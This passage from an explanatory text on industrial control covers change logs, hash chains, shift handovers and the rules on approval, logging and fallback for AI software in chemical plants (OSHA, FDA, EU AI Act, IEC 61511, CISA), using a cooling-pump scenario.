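| 14:17 | 68.5 °C | Temperature stops rising; A closes the procedure | Reactor temperature sensor |

Every later summary of the HV-2 entry has to keep the words "believed" and "reported". The flow at FT-2 supports B's report, but it does not prove that the valve is fully open. If the software shortens the entry to "HV-2 open", the next reader will assume that a sensor measured the valve's position.

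### What a hash chain can reveal

An investigator has to trust that nobody edited the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any record into a short code of fixed length, and with a good one it is practically impossible to find a different record that gives the same code. Each code in the chain also depends on the previous one:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, record<sub>i</sub>)

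A toy function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new record's value, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 1. Suppose PG-2 read only 0.2 bar, the operator approved the start anyway, and the flow reached only 10 m³ an hour. Someone later changes the reading to 2.0 bar to make the approval look reasonable.

| Record | Original value | Stored code | Code after the edit |
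|---|---|---|---|
| PG-2, in tenths of a bar | 2 (later changed to 20) | 33 | 51 |
| Approval (1 = approved) | 1 | 27 | 585 |
| FT-2, in m³ an hour | 10 | 847 | 199 |

The edit changes the code for that record and every later one, so checking the records against the stored codes reveals the change. With a function this simple, someone could easily make an edit that leaves the codes unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes.

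Someone who can edit the log may also be able to recalculate all the later codes, so the plant has to keep a copy of the latest code where that person can't change it, for example on a separate server or on a signed printout at each shift change. With the copy, the plant can also detect the deletion of the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an action that nobody logged. If B opened HV-3 by mistake and reported HV-2, the chain would preserve the false report. The flow reading is a better defence against such a report because it comes from a different source.

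### One log, three uses

| Use | Main question | What to include | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator during the event | What is different now, and what happens next? | Changes that affect the current decision | The last few minutes, plus older changes still in force |
| Briefing the next shift | What is unfinished or unusual? | Open work, temporary states and missing backups | The shift, plus anything still open |
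| Reconstructing an event | What happened, in what order, and who knew what? | Everything, including refusals and raw readings | Days or months |

A complete audit file can be too long for the operator to use. Suppose the plant has 400 control loops and the system logs a valve movement from each every ten seconds. In the 12 minutes between the trip of P-1 and the start of P-2, it writes 28,800 entries, which would take the operator eight hours to read at one entry a second.

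Showing only the newest entries does not solve this. If someone bypassed an interlock yesterday, that change may matter more than anything in the last 12 minutes. A short view should instead list each change that still affects the plant, with the old and new values, who or what made it, the evidence for it, and when it expires. At 14:13 it might read:

| Change | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
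| P-1: running → tripped, 14:00 | Equipment fault | BPCS |
| HV-2: believed shut → reported fully open, 14:09 | Field operator B | B's report; no position sensor |
| P-2: stopped → running, 14:12 | Software; A approved | FT-2 at 45 m³ an hour |

Below the list, the screen should show that the temperature is expected to stop rising by 14:17 and that the reactor now has no standby pump. Neither is a logged change, but the operator would otherwise have to work them out from the list.

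A view built only from commands would also give no sign of the clogged strainer. By the shift change at 06:00, the controller had moved the cooling valve from 50 to 83 percent open while the reactor stayed at 60 °C. Nobody had changed a setpoint or a mode, so the view would have been empty. It should therefore include any valve or controller output that is far from its expected value.

The next shift needs a longer list, covering P-1's repair, loops in manual, bypasses and their end times, and unfinished procedures. The outgoing and incoming operators should go through it together so the incoming operator can ask why a loop is in manual or who promised to repair the pump. At Bayer, the shift changed twice between the opening of the feed valve and the explosion. A handover list showing the open valve, the cold vessel and the bypassed interlock together would have given each new crew a chance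 to question the combination, although crews used to bypassing that interlock might not have.

The full file is useful enough for reconstructing events to justify its size, provided the clocks agree. If B's handheld device runs four minutes fast, the log shows HV-2 opening at 14:13, a minute after P-2 started, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the crew ran the pump dry.

There is little direct evidence that a change log improves control-room operators' understanding. In the simulator experiments where transparent displays helped licensed crews, the displays showed what the automation was doing, not a history of what had changed. Bainbridge's warning that people can write numbers in a log without noticing them also applies. The case for a short view of changes therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what an operator has time to read. A plant could test the view by stopping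 a simulator after an interruption and asking crews with and without it which equipment had changed state.

### Feeding corrections back into procedures

Logs can also show where a procedure is wrong. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried to use such findings to correct procedures. They studied computer support at Amazon Web Services, where a runbook is the written procedure for diagnosing and fixing a fault.

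Eight engineers handled 232 support tickets over 17 weeks. In the first phase, an AI agent consulted the runbook and commented on each new ticket. In the second phase, another agent also compared that comment with how the engineer had solved the problem, then suggested edits to the runbook. The weekly figures add up as follows.

| | First phase, 8 weeks | Second phase, 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
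| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |

Engineers made fewer edits per ticket after the agent began to suggest them. But the number of tickets doubled and the engineers had less time to write, so the drop does not show that the suggestions discouraged edits. During two consecutive busy weeks, 48 tickets led to two edits. The study also has no comparison period without AI. D'Antonio and Xie are optimistic about the system, which the engineers liked, but they accept that their measurements do not prove it produced more or better updates.

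Human review caught at least one bad suggestion, which told engineers to check a log file that did not exist in that context. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier feedback, because this can lead it to repeat a mistake. In a plant, a model could likewise treat "HV-2 open" in one of its own old proposals as evidence that the valve is open.

A chemical plant could copy the basic method by asking the field operator, after each manual step, whether the instruction matched the equipment. Someone then has to be responsible for the answer and have time to act on it. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that AI suggestions cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. A plant also has to review an edit more thoroughly than a software team does, partly because the law may require it.

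### Who must approve, what to record and how to fall back

Some of the main documents on these questions are binding where they apply, including the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process safety rule, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for drug manufacture, and the EU's AI Act. The international standard IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems, is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. So is the AI guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in December 2025.

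| | Who must approve | What to record | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | | | |
| OSHA | For changes, whoever the employer's written procedure names | The basis, safety effects, duration and authorisation of a change | Procedures for temporary operation, emergencies and shutdown |
| FDA | The quality unit, before it releases a batch | Who created, changed or deleted a required electronic record, and when | Backup of production data |
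| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Nobody for each action, but a competent person must oversee the system | Events that help to identify risks | A way to override the output and stop the system safely |
| **Standards and guidance** | | | |
| IEC 61511 | An authorised person, for each bypass | All bypasses | Other protection while the bypass lasts |
| CISA | Operators and engineers, especially for critical actions | The AI's inputs, outputs and times | Ordinary automation or manual control |

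None of these documents requires a person to approve every command, so a plant usually has to decide in its own procedures whether an operator must approve starting P-2.

### OSHA's process safety rule

OSHA's rule covers processes with certain hazardous chemicals above set quantities, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* is current to August 2026. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, and the part reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) has almost the same wording as OSHA's.

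Employers must write operating procedures for each phase, including startup, temporary operation and emergency shutdown, and certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. The procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. For the cooling pump, the employer should therefore decide in advance who shuts the reactor down if the HV-2 job isn't finished in time.

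Management of change is the formal review, authorisation and recording of changes to a plant, its control system or its procedures. Under OSHA's rule, an employer must consider the technical basis for a change, its effect on safety and health, the necessary changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed part of the plant starts up.

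The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the existing design specification. Replacing HV-2 with an identical hand valve would qualify, but fitting a motor would not. A new version of a language model is harder to classify. It may behave differently on the same readings even if its supplier calls it a routine update, so it is safer to treat it as a change.

According to OSHA's non-binding appendix, operators may adjust the process within its established limits, but going outside those limits requires review and approval under the change procedure. If the software proposes a feed rate above the established limit, the control-room operator therefore has no authority to accept it at the approval gate unless the change procedure allows that.

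The appendix also counts program revisions and alterations to alarms or interlocks as changes. It warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit. This process should catch changes like Bayer's undocumented revision of its control scheme.

The rule requires an employer to begin investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours and to keep the report for five years, but it does not require a log of every operator action. If the control system overwrites its detailed log after a day, the employer could start the investigation on time and still lose the most useful evidence.

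### Electronic records in drug manufacture

The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to records that other FDA rules require and that a company keeps electronically. The system must automatically record the date and time when an operator creates, changes or deletes such a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

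The last requirement would help at any approval gate. Without it, the log entry "A, 14:12" beside the start of P-2 could mean that A judged the evidence or only that A saw the message.

The FDA's manufacturing rules require a batch record to identify the people who performed and checked each significant step. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. The manufacturer must record and justify any departure from the written procedure, and the quality unit reviews the production records before it releases the batch.

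Part 11 is less strict in practice than its text suggests. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some provisions, including the one on audit trails, while continuing to enforce the underlying manufacturing rules. These rules are meant to protect product quality and keep records honest, so a drug plant could comply with all of them and still give its operators no usable view of recent changes.

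### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and they are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI in certain regulated products. The duties will not apply to a type of system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly.

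Many chemical plants may fall outside these duties. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list AI that controls a reactor making solvents. That AI could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent assessment. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

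The European Union's amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its supplier calls it. Software that proposes starting P-2 is a borderline case because it is partly meant to prevent overheating, but the SIS would still trip the reactor if the proposal were wrong or late.

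*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require an industrial system's log to include the approver's name or the values before and after a change.

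Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. It does not require approval before each action, so operation by exception could comply. Stopping the system safely takes care with a reactor, because stopping the AI mid-sequence does not stop the reaction.

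As the system's user, the plant must also provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* limits the duty to keep logs to those under the user's control and also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose. Six months would be too short for a unit that starts up once a year, because the plant could delete the record of one startup before the next.

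### Bypasses under IEC 61511

A bypass disables part of the safety instrumented system, usually so that a technician can test or repair it. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires authorisation for every bypass, a visible indication that it is active, and a log. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last.

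Suppose a technician bypasses the reactor's 75 °C trip for two hours to replace a sensor. The compensating measure might be an operator who watches a second sensor and shuts the reactor down by hand if it reaches 72 °C. The log should record the reason for the bypass, the approver, the start and end times, and the operator's name.

The bypass also changes the decision about P-2. With the SIS working, a slow or mistaken approval ends in a trip, but during the bypass it could end in an explosion if the operator keeping watch is distracted. The approval screen should therefore show the bypass, and the software should count down to 72 °C instead of 75 °C.

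The standard also normally requires a manual way to shut the plant down, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the SIS's logic. The standard's bypass rules do not automatically cover interlocks in the BPCS, but in a US plant covered by OSHA's rule, bypassing one would still usually need review as a temporary change.

OSHA's rule also gives standards like this one some legal weight. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and they may cite IEC 61511 or its US version as evidence.

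### The December 2025 guidance on AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) deals most directly with AI in control systems, but it creates no legal duties. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write it. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a BPCS.

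It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An approval gate meets this advice only if the operator really judges the proposals.

For AI that only gives recommendations, CISA suggests sending the recommendations through the plant's existing change process. This suits advice such as "replace this pump next month", but it cannot work for P-2 if the review takes days and the reactor trips in 30 minutes. The plant could still follow this suggestion by reviewing the permitted commands, their limits and the manual procedure in advance, then having the operator approve each use.

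CISA recommends that plants be able to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and that they set performance thresholds at which they do so. A plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA also recommends training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses.

The guidance recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. The cooling-pump log should therefore show the start command as the software's action, with A's approval. If the software sent the command using A's login, an investigator could not tell whether A had started the pump by hand.

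CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back in, which would limit how the approval gate works. A model outside that network could recommend starting P-2 but could not send the command. The operator would have to enter it at the console or approve it in separate software inside the network. This protects the plant if someone compromises the model, but the extra step takes time, and the operator could enter the wrong pump.
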